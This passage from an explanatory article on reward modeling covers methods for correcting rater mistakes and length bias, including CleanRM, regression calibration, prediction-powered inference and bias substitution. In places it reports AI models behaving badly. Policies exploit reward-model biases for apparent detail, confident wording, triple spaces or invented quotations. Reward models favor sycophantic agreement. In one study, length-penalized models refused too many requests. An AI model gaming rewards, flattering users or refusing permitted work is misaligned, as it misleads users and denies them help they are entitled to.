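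Developers can avoid negative weights with forward correction, which adds the raters' mistakes to the model's predictions instead of removing them from the penalties. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good, raters should approve it with probability 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 84%, and the developer trains the model so that this figure matches the recorded ratings. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) brought corrections of this kind to large neural networks. Forward correction also needs the error rates.

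### Error rates that differ between outputs

Using one pair of error rates for every output can make a bias worse. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the miss rates were 43% for cautious answers and 91% for assertive ones. If 20% of each kind are wrong and there are no false alarms, raters with these miss rates mark 11.4% of cautious answers and 1.8% of assertive ones as wrong. Correcting both figures with the average miss rate of 67% gives 35% and 5%, which widens the gap in favor of assertive answers from about 10 percentage points to about 30. Correcting each kind with its own miss rate gives 20% for both.

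A developer can measure error rates separately for a few kinds of answer, but not for every combination of topic, length and tone. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network on a small set of clean labels to predict both error rates from the text of each answer. The method works with yes-or-no labels, such as likes, on single answers.

CleanRM first uses the predicted error rates to turn each rating into an estimate of the true label:

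$$\text{recovered label}=\frac{\text{rating}-m}{1-a-m}$$

With error rates of 5% and 40%, an approval (1) becomes 1.09 and a rejection (0) becomes −0.73. Neither is a sensible label for a single answer, but if 70% of ratings are approvals, the corrected values average 0.55, the same as in the first calculation.

CleanRM then compares the recovered labels with the clean ones by optimal transport, a method that matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two items is the difference between their labels plus the distance between their texts, as measured with a language model. Suppose an answer about refunds has a recovered label of 0.9 and one about taxes has 0.2, while the clean set contains a good refund answer (1) and a bad tax answer (0). If the distance is 0 for texts on the same topic and 1 otherwise, matching by topic gives a total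 mismatch of 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. The other matching gives 3.7. CleanRM adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the smallest total mismatch, then trains the reward model with the corrected penalties above.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. HelpSteer has human scores for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for overall quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF has people's and language models' ratings of how severe a harm is. The researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels and treated these as the truth. They set aside 5% of the training labels as the clean set and simulated all the errors by flipping some of the other labels at random. Each answer's chance of a flip depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels.

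They compared CleanRM with ordinary training and 20 other methods for noisy labels, eight of which also used the clean set. The results below show $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that the reward model's predictions explain. $R^2$ is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
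| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected penalties, one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, separate rates for each answer | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best of the other 20 methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, letting the error rates vary accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement over ordinary training. CleanRM's advantage over TrainRef is modest, and several other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset.

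The better reward models also produced safer language models. Pan and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, then had another AI model judge the responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On the HarmBench benchmark, 66.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers were safe after ordinary reward modeling, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the figures were 52.2%, 66.7% and 69.6%.

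### Testing CleanRM's assumptions

CleanRM assumes that the two error rates sum to less than one for every answer, which means raters are more likely to approve an answer if it is good than if it is bad. If raters cannot see a flaw, they might approve 95% of good answers and 95% of flawed ones. The error rates are then 5% and 95%, which sum to one, so the formula divides by zero. If flawed answers look better than good ones and raters approve 97% of the flawed ones, the rates sum to 1.02. The equations would still have a solution, in which an approval counts against an answer, but CleanRM's assumption excludes it.

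The weights also become large when the two error rates sum to slightly less than one. With a miss rate of 91% and no false alarms, the weights for a rejected answer are about 11 and −10. Pan and colleagues varied the noise only up to 20% in each direction, so the sum was at most 0.40. CleanRM stayed reliable in that range, even with a fifth of its clean labels, but the tests don't show how well it would work with raters who miss most errors.

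The method also has to estimate two error rates, but its clean labels and noisy ratings belong to different answers, so no answer has both. Suppose raters approve 70% of answers of some kind, and 55% of similar answers are good. Raters might be rejecting 5% of good answers and approving 40% of bad ones, or rejecting no good answers and approving 34% of bad ones. To rule out such alternatives, the proof assumes that every small neighborhood of similar texts contains both good and bad answers, and that matching can tell the two apart. This assumption is awkward for a reward model, which works best when good and bad answers look different. A developer with a real checked subset could also collect ordinary ratings for the checked answers and count the mistakes directly.

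The "clean" labels also contain some errors. In a related paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers used a program that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Such programs look for labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, so they are unlikely to find mistakes that most raters share. If the original raters favored long answers, for example, the labels that CleanRM treats as correct reflect that preference.

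### Replacing a rating with the expected quality

Regression calibration works in the opposite direction from the Rogan–Gladen correction. Instead of asking how raters respond to good and bad answers, the developer asks how good an answer is likely to be, given its rating. In the running example, 74% of approved answers and 9% of rejected ones are correct. Replacing each rating with the matching figure gives

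$$0.70\times 0.74+0.30\times 0.09\approx 0.55$$

For numerical scores with purely random error, and bell-shaped distributions of quality and error, the expected quality is

$$\text{expected quality}=\text{average}+\lambda\,(\text{rating}-\text{average})$$

where $\lambda$ is the attenuation factor. If answers average 6 points and $\lambda$ is 0.8, an answer rated 9 has an expected quality of 8.4, because part of its high rating was probably luck.

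The two corrections agree when the checked subset is a random sample of the outputs being measured. They can disagree when a developer reuses old checks on a new batch, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in a lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*. Suppose raters approve 81% of a new model's answers. If the raters' error rates are unchanged, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates that 75% of the answers are correct. If approved answers are still correct 74% of the time and rejected ones 9% of the time, regression calibration estimates 62%. Dell and Rambachan prove that both assumptions can hold only if the two batches have the same share of correct answers or the ratings perfectly determine which answers are correct.

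They also work out the cost of choosing the wrong one. If the error rates are what stays the same, regression calibration gives

$$\theta_{\text{old}}+\kappa\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of the variation in true quality that the ratings explain. Here $\kappa$ is 0.36, so the estimate is 0.55 + 0.36 × (0.75 − 0.55), or 62%. The method detects only about a third of the real improvement. In the opposite case, the Rogan–Gladen correction exaggerates the change by dividing it by $\kappa$.

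To choose between them, Dell and Rambachan suggest asking whether the truth produces the measurement or the measurement only predicts the truth. Burning a field changes its satellite image, so there is a physical reason to expect a program that detects burning to have the same error rates elsewhere. Phone records only predict how much a household consumes, so it is more reasonable to assume that the same records imply the same expected consumption elsewhere. By this reasoning, the Rogan–Gladen correction suits raters who look for bugs, and regression calibration suits raters who guess from an author's reputation. Both assumptions may fail if the new model's bugs are harder to find.

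Researchers can sometimes test the assumption of stable error rates without new checks. Raters who approve 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones must approve between 40% and 95% of any large batch. If they approve 97% of a large new batch, their error rates have changed. The other assumption has no such test, because it concerns the true quality of answers that nobody has checked.

The same problem arises when a developer trains a reward model on 0.74 and 0.09 in place of approvals and rejections, because different kinds of answer act like different batches. If raters make mistakes at the same rates on all of them, a kind of answer that is 75% correct receives an average target of 62%, so the reward model underestimates the differences between kinds of answer. Calibrating each kind separately solves this but requires more checks.

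### Adding a correction from the checked outputs

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require a model of the raters' mistakes. It takes the average rating of all the outputs and adds the average difference between truth and rating in the checked subset:

$$\hat\theta=\text{average rating}_{\text{all}}+\text{average}\,(\text{truth}-\text{rating})_{\text{checked}}$$

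Suppose raters approve 70% of all answers. The developer checks 200 at random and finds that 113 (56.5%) are correct, although raters approved 144 (72%). The correction is 56.5% − 72%, or −15.5 points, which lowers the estimated share of correct answers from 70% to 54.5%. The checked answers alone would have given 56.5%, but raters approved 72% of them compared with 70% of all answers, which suggests that this sample was slightly better than average.

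A later version multiplies the ratings by a weight, both in the overall average and in the correction, so that unreliable ratings have less influence. In this example the best weight is 0.65, which gives 55.2%. With 200 random checks and an unlimited number of ratings, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.7 points |
| Checked answers alone | 3.5 points |
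| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.8 points |
| Regression calibration | 2.8 points |

Without any ratings, the developer would need about 310 checks to reach an error of 2.8 points, so the ratings save roughly 110 checks. Less accurate raters would save fewer.

Prediction-powered inference allows for any kind of rating error, including shared errors and hidden flaws, as long as the checks are reliable and the developer chose the outputs at random. Developers can apply the same idea to training:

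$$\text{corrected penalty}=\text{average}\,L(\text{rating})_{\text{all}}+\text{average}\,[L(\text{truth})-L(\text{rating})]_{\text{checked}}$$

If the ordinary penalty averages 0.50 on all outputs, and the checked outputs average 0.62 with true labels and 0.48 with ratings, the corrected penalty is 0.50 + 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.64. Because this formula subtracts a penalty, a large reward model could artificially lower the result by memorizing the checked outputs. Those outputs also become less representative as training changes what the policy writes.

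Shen and colleagues estimate a language model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, but restrict the error rates to a range that the checked subset makes plausible. If the judge had missed 8 of 20 checked failures, for example, the method would allow miss rates from about 29% to 53%. This restriction introduces a small bias but makes the estimate vary less when there are few checks. The method's squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that used the same error rates for all outputs. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence made its squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The unreliable judges in this study were language models, so it does not test the method on human error.

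### Weighting ratings by reliability

A developer can also give unreliable ratings less weight instead of correcting them. This avoids large negative weights and can work without a checked subset, but it doesn't generally remove a systematic error. If 60% of raters pick the worse of two answers because they all miss the same bug, halving the weight of every choice leaves the split at 60 to 40. Weighting helps only if mistaken choices get less weight than correct ones, or if the reward model can learn from other examples to prefer the better answer.

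*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) relies on other examples and adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's choice is likely to reflect the rater's real values. Suppose raters pick the factually correct answer 90% of the time on easy questions but only 40% of the time on hard ones, where they cannot check the facts. If the two kinds of question are equally common and have equal weight, the correct answer wins 65% of choices. If each hard question counts for only a fifth as much as an easy one, the correct answer wins 82% of the weighted choices, and the reward model learns to reward accuracy more. This assumes that people care as much about accuracy on hard questions as on easy ones. The researchers report that their reward models rewarded factuality more than existing methods did.

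According to Horter and colleagues, approaches of this kind estimate reliability from signals such as the time a rater spent or how difficult the question seems. They object that this also reduces the weight of correct answers to difficult questions, which are especially informative. Their own method therefore looks at which answer the rater chose. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets the rationality parameter $\beta$ to

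$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls above it. With $t=0.5$ and $k=10$, a choice with an 80% probability of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.05, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.95. If three raters fall for the bias and one does not, the three start with a combined influence of about 0.14, so the reward model learns from the fourth rater instead.

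Horter and colleagues simulated such raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, the language model correctly answered 42.4% of 2,900 test questions about cognitive biases. After training, it answered 1.8% correctly with a fixed $\beta$ and 67.6% with the adjusted $\beta$. When biased and unbiased choices were equally common, the trained model answered 47.9% correctly with a fixed $\beta$ and 82.7% with the adjusted one.

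The improvement depended on whether the language model could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than guessing. The method also used known answers to choose $t$ and $k$ and to correct the detector's judgments, with 20 examples for each type of bias. Most of the useful information therefore came from the detector and these answers, not from the simulated raters.

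*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* contrasts changing $\beta$ with using a fixed flip rate, which implies a different kind of mistake. If two answers differ by 1 point, a rater with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a rater who flips 20% of choices picks it 64% of the time. At a difference of 5 points, the figures are 92% and 80%. A low $\beta$ therefore describes raters who struggle when two answers are close in quality, while a flip rate describes raters who also get obvious cases wrong. A negative $\beta$ describes a rater who reliably picks the worse answer, so their choices are useful once reversed.

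*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits a separate $\beta$ to each type of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations. In a study with real users, the system learned more from questions chosen using the fitted values than from questions chosen using a single default.

### Reliability estimated from agreement

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested weighting on real human ratings of chatbot answers. Their method, RGPO, uses the Dawid–Skene model to estimate how reliable each rater is and which answer in each pair is better, or whether the two are tied. It drops the ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It then trains the policy directly on the weighted choices, without a separate reward model.

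The weight depends on $H$, the entropy of the raters' votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split:

$$\text{weight}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(1-H)+1\right]$$

Suppose two raters with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 prefer answer A, and a third with a reliability of 0.6 prefers B. A gets 70% of the weighted vote, so $H$ is 0.88 and the pair gets a weight of 0.56. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

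One dataset had 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. The other had 11,824 comparisons but no record of who made them, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the list as if it identified a rater. They trained two language models with three methods on each dataset. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 benchmark results, often by only one or two points. For a Llama model trained with the most common method, the win rate on difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

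The weights contributed less than the estimated labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but used simple majority labels, the Llama model's win rate was 42.5%, lower than with ordinary training. With the estimated labels and no weights, it was 45.4%. The estimation step also classified 29% of the pairs in the first dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, so part of the benefit may have come from discarding pairs with no clear winner.

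RGPO is the only one of these language-model methods with detailed results on errors that people made, whereas CleanRM and the method of Horter and colleagues corrected errors that the researchers had added. But Huang and colleagues had no checked subset, so they could not test whether RGPO's reliability scores for raters were right. A rater who notices a bug that everyone else misses gets a low score for disagreeing. They also found that many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had rated very few answers. The benchmark results show that RGPO produced better-performing models, but not that it recovered the true quality of the answers.

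*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly weights each choice by the estimated probability that it is correct. Suppose the model being trained gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, and raters are right 80% of the time. A recorded choice of A is then correct with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90%, while a choice of B is correct with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Choices that agree with the model therefore count for more, which helps if the model is right but reinforces its mistakes if it is wrong. A checked subset could show which is happening.

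## Removing a known bias from a reward model

Developers often correct a reward model for one surface feature they already suspect of causing bias, usually length, without checking any outputs. Instead, they rely on an assumption about how that feature relates to true quality. They cannot test this assumption with ratings alone, because ratings alone are not enough to identify length bias.

### Subtracting the effect of length

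The simplest methods adjust the scores of a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as an underlying score plus a bonus that depends only on length. They use regression to predict the score from the length, then subtract the prediction. With a straight-line fit, this amounts to

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{score}-b\,(\text{length}-\text{average length})$$

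where $b$ is the slope of the line. Suppose answers average 200 words and scores rise by 1 point per 100 words. A 300-word answer that scores 8 drops to 7, and a 100-word answer that scores 6.5 rises to 7.5, so the short answer now ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues fit a curve instead of a line by running a separate regression at each length, giving the most weight to answers of similar length. They assume that long and short answers are equally good on average. Their method raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 2 for subtracting a fixed 1 point per 1,000 characters. Their method requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

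### Penalties and separate outputs

A length penalty applies the same idea during policy training. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word, and chooses that amount rather than estimating it.

Another approach, ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives the reward model two outputs. One learns to track length, and the other learns to predict people's choices while staying uncorrelated with length. The developer discards the first output and trains the policy on the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 studies of such corrections and reports mixed results for ODIN. In the original tests, ODIN's policies outscored ordinary ones that wrote answers of the same length. When Bu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on other data, an AI judge preferred its answers 28% of the time and those from ordinary training 31%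 of the time. ODIN's answers were about a fifth shorter in that comparison, so it did not control for length as the original tests did.

Bu and colleagues keep the length output and let its influence depend on the prompt:

$$\text{reward}=\text{quality output}+w(\text{prompt})\times\text{length output}$$

An answer with a quality output of 5 and a length output of 2 gets a reward of 6.6 if $w$ is 0.8, as it might be for a request to explain a contract, and 5 if $w$ is 0, as for a yes-or-no question. The judge preferred this method's answers 37% of the time and those from ordinary training 28% of the time, although this method's answers were shorter on average (228 tokens against 261, a token being a word or part of one). The comparison used a single training run. The method fits the evidence that the effect of length varies with the prompt. However, the reward model learns $w$ from the same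 ratings, so it may learn the raters' bias for each kind of prompt along with the real need for detail.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change what the reward model computes before it produces a score. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers average the lists for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of one, is a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then remove it:

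$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. Suppose the list has just two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the score is half the first plus the second. An answer with the list (3, 4) scores 5.5. If $p$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1, the new list is (0, 4) and the score is 4.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words and two versions of the correct answer, a concise one of about 171 words and a wordy one of about 477. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether it was concise or wordy. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had selected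 the training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction narrowed the gap between the concise and wordy versions for both the oldest model and these newer ones.

The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on a broader benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It had little practical benefit for the newer models. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The entire gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

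The method also reduced a bias against hedged answers, but it failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored answers that agreed in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the direction for agreement is (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with correctness. Removing it from (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), so the number for correctness falls from 4 to 1.12.

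### Over-correction

Correcting for length removes some of the true quality from the scores whenever longer answers really are better. In the first example, suppose only 0.4 points of the 1-point slope are bias, and the other 0.6 reflect useful explanation. Removing only the bias would give the long answer 7.6 and the short one 6.9. Removing the whole slope gives them 7 and 7.5, which ranks the worse answer first.

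Some developers have tried to prevent length bias by balancing the training data so that length no longer predicts which answer people chose. Lamparth and colleagues report that in tests by Singhal and colleagues, balancing cut one reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, when guessing would give 50%. Bu and colleagues found a drop of only 3.2 points on the same dataset, but the resulting policy lost to an ordinarily trained one in 45% of comparisons and won 25%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before any training on ratings. Both balancing and the two-output method more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

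A developer can check for over-correction by applying only part of the correction. If some fraction of it produces a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction makes the policy worse, the feature was probably carrying useful information. Fein and colleagues found that the best strength differed between models when they removed a preference for stated confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favored and whether its preferred answer was right. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did about as well at half strength as with no correction.

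Over-correction can also come from pooling different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to answers of 100 and 200 words to a simple question, and 9 points to answers of 500 and 600 words to a request for an essay. It has no preference for length within either prompt. But a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.94 points per 100 words, so the correction makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.94 points lower than the shorter one.

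Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied Huang and colleagues' method to five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and the four newer models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. On math problems, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores after the correction, and one model's accuracy at picking the best of 64 answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

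On the general prompts, the correction made the selected answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two, with no clear change for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both studies, so they were comparing a rival method with their own. They used the rival method's standard settings and did not tune it for each reward model.

### When word count is a poor measure

Bias can also survive a correction if raters respond to something that word count measures badly. Judges seem to reward answers for looking detailed more than for having many words. Suppose raters add $c$ points for every apparent detail, whether or not it is useful. Word count rises with the number of details, but it also varies for other reasons. It is therefore a noisy measure of detail, and the regression underestimates the effect, just as random error in an input shrinks a slope. If a share $\lambda$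 of the variance in word count comes from apparent detail, and true quality is unrelated to length, then

$$\text{bonus left after correction}=c\,(1-\lambda)\ \text{per detail}$$

Suppose $c$ is 1, each detail takes 20 words and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The true bonus is 0.05 points per word of detail, but the regression estimate is 0.04. An answer with three extra details and 60 extra words gained 3 points from the bias. The correction subtracts 2.4, so a fifth of the bias remains. An answer with 60 extra words of plain explanation and no extra details gained nothing from the bias, but it also loses 2.4 points.

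In this example, a policy could still exploit the bias after the correction. Replacing 20 words of plain explanation with one more apparent detail would earn the full point without changing the length. The usual test would suggest that the bias is gone, because the corrected scores have no correlation with word count. A measure that tracked detail more closely than word count does would leave less bias, but the developer cannot calculate $\lambda$ without measuring apparent detail itself.

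### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when correcting one bias causes a policy to rely on another. They compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, checking whether true quality changed and whether any surface feature changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True quality | No other surface feature changes | Another surface feature changes |
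|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

Bias substitution covers the two outcomes in which another surface feature changes and true quality does not improve. For example, a length penalty might lead a policy to drop its caveats, which makes its answers shorter and more confident but no more accurate. Any change in another surface feature counts, including a decrease, so bias substitution does not always mean that the policy is exploiting a second bias. In a contaminated success, the policy picks up a new bias, but the benefit of removing the old one outweighs the harm.

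The effect of a correction can also depend on the data used to estimate it. A length correction estimated from people's choices may differ from one estimated from an AI judge's choices, because people and the judge may associate length with different qualities.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four of these outcomes (success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and over-correction) can produce identical results on such a test, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

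Their proof uses a reward model that gives 1 point per unit for each of three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy has any true value. The correction removes the reward for length. If the features follow bell-shaped distributions with a variance of 1, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, training changes the average of feature $k$ by

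$$\text{shift}_k=\sum_j r_{kj}\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the reward for feature $j$ and $r_{kj}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$ in the starting model's answers. Suppose length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Training on the original reward raises accuracy by 0.5 + 1, or 1.5, because pushing the model toward longer answers also makes them more accurate. Training on the corrected reward raises it by only 1, so the correction costs 0.5.

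The table applies the formula to four starting models. The numbers follow the proof, except that the correlation between length and confidence is negative here, so that confidence rises when the reward for length disappears:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
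| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and the answers' true quality is the same, so every score a developer could calculate from the test is the same too. Knowing the true quality of the test answers doesn't help, because the outcomes differ only because of what each starting model tends to write.

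Tests that only compare rankings also don't detect changes in the size of the gaps between scores. A correction often changes these gaps, which affects how far training moves the policy.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can miss the difference, not that it usually does. It also applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who tests on the starting model's own answers can predict the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training would favor, although the prediction becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the model rarely writes. Fixed tests are somewhat informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the performance of the resulting policies.

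### An experiment with length penalties

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a leading public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each setting. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, where each model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

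| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With a penalty of 8, the model became less accurate on open questions but slightly more confident, and its confidence became less informative. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who tested only that would have seen shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

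Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models' tendency to favor confident wording, combined with a length penalty that discourages caveats. They did not check whether the reward model favored confidence in these answers, or whether the penalized models refused more questions. Confidence rose by only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the damage came from wrong answers rather than a more confident tone.

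The result also looks a lot like over-correction. Ordinary training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because it cut them off at 256, so there was little length bias to remove. A penalty of 4 returned the answers to about their original length, with changes in confidence and accuracy small enough to be due to chance. The clear harm appeared at a penalty of 8, which made the answers 11% shorter than before training. The small rise in confidence is enough to count as substitution under the definition, but the experiment does not show that one bias replaced the other.

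The trivia accuracy of 41% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one training dataset, and the same AI judge graded all the trivia answers.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, although there was some reason to expect it to. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. In an earlier study, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other models with a length penalty and noticed a different side effect: the models refused too many requests. They gave examples of these refusals but did not count how many more there were than without the penalty.

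### Testing the trained policy

None of the 30 published studies in the survey reported enough to establish that a correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. In one of those two, by Fein and colleagues, the correction improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. Another twelve studies showed that the corrected reward produced a better policy but did not measure enough other surface features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy. No study measured whether the policy had become more confident. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the evidence is incomplete.

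Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then comparing their answers on true quality and on every surface feature of concern. The proof is short because these comparisons define the outcomes. To use less compute, the developer can instead have each reward model pick the best of many answers from the same starting model. The researchers recommend using at least two unrelated starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

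This test requires a measure of true quality for answers that did not exist before training, so the developer still needs a checked subset, drawn from the new policy's answers. The result covers only the features that the developer thought to measure, and it would be hard to list every relevant feature in advance. For example, an earlier audit of the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment found that the model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official.

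## How selection and training enlarge rating errors

A developer who picks the best-rated of many outputs tends to pick one with a large positive error as well as high quality. Suppose quality and error are unrelated, both follow bell-shaped distributions with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the rating is their sum. An output chosen at random has an average error of 0. The best-rated of 100 outputs has an average rating of about 3.5, half of which is error.

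| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average rating | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | Winner's quality if ratings had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection still helps here, because the winner's quality keeps rising and is always 71% of what perfect ratings would achieve. But the winner's rating overstates its quality by a growing amount.

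Developers select outputs this way when they sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Training a policy has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring an answer again doesn't reduce the error, because the reward model gives the same score each time. Collecting more human ratings reduces only the errors that raters don't share. If shared error accounts for half of the error variance, an unlimited number of raters would lower the error of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from 1.77 to 1.02 and raise its quality to 2.05.

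### Corrections that change the winner

In this example, true quality accounts for half of the variance in ratings, so an output's expected quality is half its rating. Regression calibration would therefore halve every score. The winner's corrected score would average 1.77, which matches its average true quality, but the same output would still win because halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

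Correcting scores for rating error can change which output ranks first only if the correction is different for different outputs. Suppose a short factual answer scores 2 and a long proof scores 4, where 0 is average for both kinds. True quality accounts for 80% of the variance in ratings of factual answers but only 20% in ratings of proofs, because raters often misjudge proofs. The expected quality is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, for the factual answer and 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, for the proof, so the factual answer is the better choice despite its lower score.

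Ignoring this difference can lead a developer to choose a worse output. Suppose a batch contains 50 proofs and 50 factual answers, and both kinds vary equally in true quality. On average, the best-rated proof has a score of 5.0 and a quality of 1.0, while the best-rated factual answer has a score of 2.5 and a quality of 2.0. A developer who compares raw scores would nearly always choose the proof. Selection on raw scores generally favors the kinds of output that raters judge least reliably, because the scores for those outputs are the most spread out.

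Subtracting a bonus for length or tone can also change the winner, though training may then cause bias substitution.

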